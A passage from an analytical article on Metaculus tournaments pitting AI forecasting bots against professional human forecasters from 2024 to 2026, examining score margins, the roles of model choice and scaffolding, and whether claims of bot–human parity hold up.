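| Summer 2026 | 274 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The interval is roughly the range of long-run averages that would fit the season's results. It includes zero for the last quarter of 2024 and both seasons of 2026, so none of those seasons is enough on its own to show that the Pros were better. The summer interval is back-calculated from two p-values that Wilson reports, 0.935 for the Pros' lead and 0.784 for the change since spring. Both imply a margin of about six points either way.

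The p-values are hard to compare because Metaculus calculates them in two ways. The spring figure, 0.247, is the chance of a Pro lead at least as big as the one observed if the teams were equally good. The summer figure, 0.935, counts equally big leads by either side. The spring figure would be about 0.49 if calculated the same way, so the increase is smaller than it looks.

The spring interval is less than half as wide as any of the earlier ones, though the number of shared questions barely changed (99, against 93 in Q2 2025). The gap between the two teams' scores must therefore have varied much less from question to question. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of that gap fell from about 42 points to 18. The bots' forecasts were probably much more like the Pros' than before.

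Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025 but seems never to have published a Pro comparison for it. Its news page lists a survey of that season's bot builders but no Pro comparison, and the spring report treats Q2 2025 as the previous one. Most of the narrowing therefore happened between two measurements about nine months apart.

### Why the bots started behind and seemed to get worse

In the first season, the Pros' average probability was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't. For the bots, the difference was 21 points. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have a difference of zero, so the bots could tell likely events from unlikely ones, but not nearly as well as the Pros. The bots were also inconsistent across linked questions, as with the measles forecasts that Turan described.

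Metaculus claimed in the headline of its next report that bots were "closing the gap". Readers objected, and Metaculus conceded the point. The score had moved by only 2.4 points, while each season's margin of error was about ten, and the bot team that quarter consisted of a single bot. The score then got worse in each of the next two seasons.

The bots' score could have fallen without the bots getting worse. The question types that Metaculus added in early 2025 lowered their average. In Q2 2025 the bots scored −32.9 on multiple choice and −23.2 on numeric questions, against −14.8 on yes/no questions. The new types explain only part of the decline, because the score on yes/no questions alone was still no better than in 2024. The Pros had also had a year to practise as a team, and a head-to-head score falls if the bots improve more slowly than the Pros do.

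The best evidence that the bots were improving comes from Metaculus's GPT-4o bot, which hardly changed but fell in the rankings. It finished 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If it stayed about as good as before, its rivals must have overtaken it. Metaculus considered this weak evidence, partly because ranks depend on who enters and when. Its bot using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a more erratic record, finishing 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th.

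Another problem with using an old model as a yardstick is that its knowledge goes out of date. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus' summary of 11 of its analyses, advises builders to use recent models for this reason. It cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Some of the GPT-4o bot's slide may therefore be its own decline, but a drop from near the top to near the bottom within six months seems too steep for ageing alone.

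### What had changed by 2026

The bots improved on every type of question:

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

A change in the mix of questions can't produce this pattern. But the samples are small (only nine of the spring questions were multiple choice), and the positive numeric score isn't strong evidence that bots are better with numbers. The new timetable, which let the bots forecast at the end of the Pros' three days, may also have helped them, but probably by much less than 19 points.

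The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were bigger. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, the Pros would have won that many only about once in 200 seasons. So the Pros may well have been better on a typical question and lost most of their advantage on a few where they were badly wrong. The scoring rule rightly penalizes such mistakes, but this lets a handful of questions determine the average. Another 99 questions could easily have given the Pros a clearer win.

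### Better models or better scaffolding?

Metaculus's own bots add very little to the model they run on, which makes them a useful baseline. The best of them finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments, ahead of nearly all of the more elaborate entries. Metaculus concluded from this that the choice of model mattered most.

The Q2 2025 winner, a hobbyist who goes by Panshul42, built a bot that wrote one research report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, then combined five forecasts from three models. It scored 5,899 points. The runner-up, one of Metaculus's basic bots running OpenAI's o3, scored 5,131, a difference well within the margin of error.

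That comparison slightly favors the simple bot, because most builders avoided o3 that season due to its cost. When bots used the same model, scaffolding sometimes seemed to help. A former Metaculus employee, who had written the original prompts for the house bots, entered a bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 3,288. Metaculus's bot with the same model scored 1,535, though here too the margins of error overlapped. The former employee's bot used a carefully revised prompt, combined several forecasts and avoided extreme probabilities.

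By fall 2025, most builders had followed the advice about models. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 34 used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The best basic house bot dropped to 14th of 134 that season and to 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everybody has a good model.

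Metaculus also estimates that good scaffolding is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the models. In fall 2025, the top five bots with scaffolding beat a basic bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the lead by the monthly improvement gives a range of about six to twelve months. Even this range is probably too high for a typical builder, because the top five were selected by their scores, which were partly due to luck.

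The house bot's fall to 18th in spring 2026 is hard to interpret because builders could switch to new models during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged. The ten highest-placed builders who answered that season's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Metaculus's best bot ran GPT-5.1. The leading builders may have been ahead because of their scaffolding, their newer models or both. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a bot's score of any survey feature, at 0.42, but none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

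Comparisons among the house bots give cleaner evidence about models. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model work for longer before it answers. All eight scored higher at the higher setting, with GPT-5.1's average rising from 4.56 to 11.32. Changing the search service made no clear difference across eleven set-ups with the same model. Other changes to research, such as following up on what a first search finds, might still help. The fall 2025 prize winners' bots called a model about 28 times per question, usually for a mixture of research, forecasting, criticism and combining answers, compared with 7 times for the other respondents' bots.

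Model choice explains most of the difference in the bots' performance until mid-2025. Scaffolding has probably mattered more since then, though how much more is still unclear. A fair test would be to run the winners' scaffolding and Metaculus's basic prompt on the same new model throughout a season.

### What parity means

By summer 2026, people were describing bots as level with the best human forecasters. This could mean that the best bots match an individual Pro, that a team of bots matches a team of Pros, or just that there is no detectable difference between bots and Pros in the data.

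Comparisons of individual forecasters provide the strongest evidence that at least some bots are now as accurate as some Pros, or close to it. In Q2 2025, all ten Pros ranked above every bot on the shared questions. Nine did so in spring 2026, but only four did in summer 2026, when Pros took six of the top ten places.

The fall from nine to four probably overstates how much changed between the two seasons. The ranking uses total scores, so a bot that leaves questions unanswered ranks lower. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished below all ten Pros, although its average score was higher than six of theirs. That average was very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35. The summer tournament also had 101 more bots, which made it more likely that one would finish near the top by luck.

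Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the site's ordinary users. Metaculus's best-placed bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that fall and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. The spring 2026 finish, in the top 3%, overstates how close the bot came to the best humans, because many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

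The specialist companies did better. Preseen, a startup that builds forecasting AI, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the result a "statistical dead heat", since any contest on about fifty questions involves a lot of luck. That fairly describes the leading entrants, but third place in one contest is not enough evidence for the claim in the article's title.

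In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were now close. Bots then held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, as the article discloses, and so has an interest in the answer. This public reversal by a skilled forecaster is still some evidence that the gap has narrowed, and anyone can check the leaderboard.

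It is harder to tell whether the bot team matches the Pro team, because combining forecasts helps people as well as programs. The two 2026 seasons together give the bots a score of about −1 against the Pros, with an interval of roughly −4 to 2, if the true gap was the same in both. A score of −4 would mean that when the Pros gave the right answer to a yes/no question 50%, the bots gave it about 48%. The interval rules out a Pro lead as large as those of 2025, but it doesn't show that the teams are equal, and Metaculus warned readers not to mistake the spring result for a tie. By the same reasoning, the headline "Pros Beat Bots" overstates the summer's lead of 0.26.

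Metaculus's own summary from May 2026 gives a very different impression, describing the Pros as ahead every quarter "by a large margin", but the four comparisons behind that phrase ended in June 2025. The spring tournament's last questions were just resolving when the summary came out, and the results weren't published until 2 September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). In the summary, Metaculus expected bots to approach the level of individual Pros soon, but not that of the Pro team. It also projected that basic bots with a single prompt would overtake the Pros around June 2027. That projection is still open, because the bot team consists of the best entries and its results are little evidence of how basic bots perform.

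The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 finding of parity between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench mainly supports the claim that the data can't distinguish the two. ForecastBench asks only yes/no questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *The Copier Line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark's scores, quotes the institute's p-values for four leading AI entries, which run from 0.14 to 0.41. None of these tests found a clear difference between an AI and the superforecasters, which can happen because a test has too little data as well as because the two perform equally well.

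*The Copier Line* raises a more awkward problem with the market questions, which make up half of ForecastBench. The benchmark shows forecasters the current market price, and of 527 forecasters, human and AI, 442 scored worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it. Two forecasters who both stay close to the price will get similar scores even if their abilities differ, so parity between people and AI systems on these questions may partly reflect their access to the same good source. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this by hiding human forecasts from the bots, though the bots can look for prices elsewhere.

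In November 2026, Alexander cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup to support the view that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. "Equal" is reasonable for the best individuals, but the Pro comparisons don't yet support "beat", because the bot team has not won a season. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought it still trailed the top superforecasters on them.

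Human and AI forecasters can also both be wrong. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. One miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander says the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.
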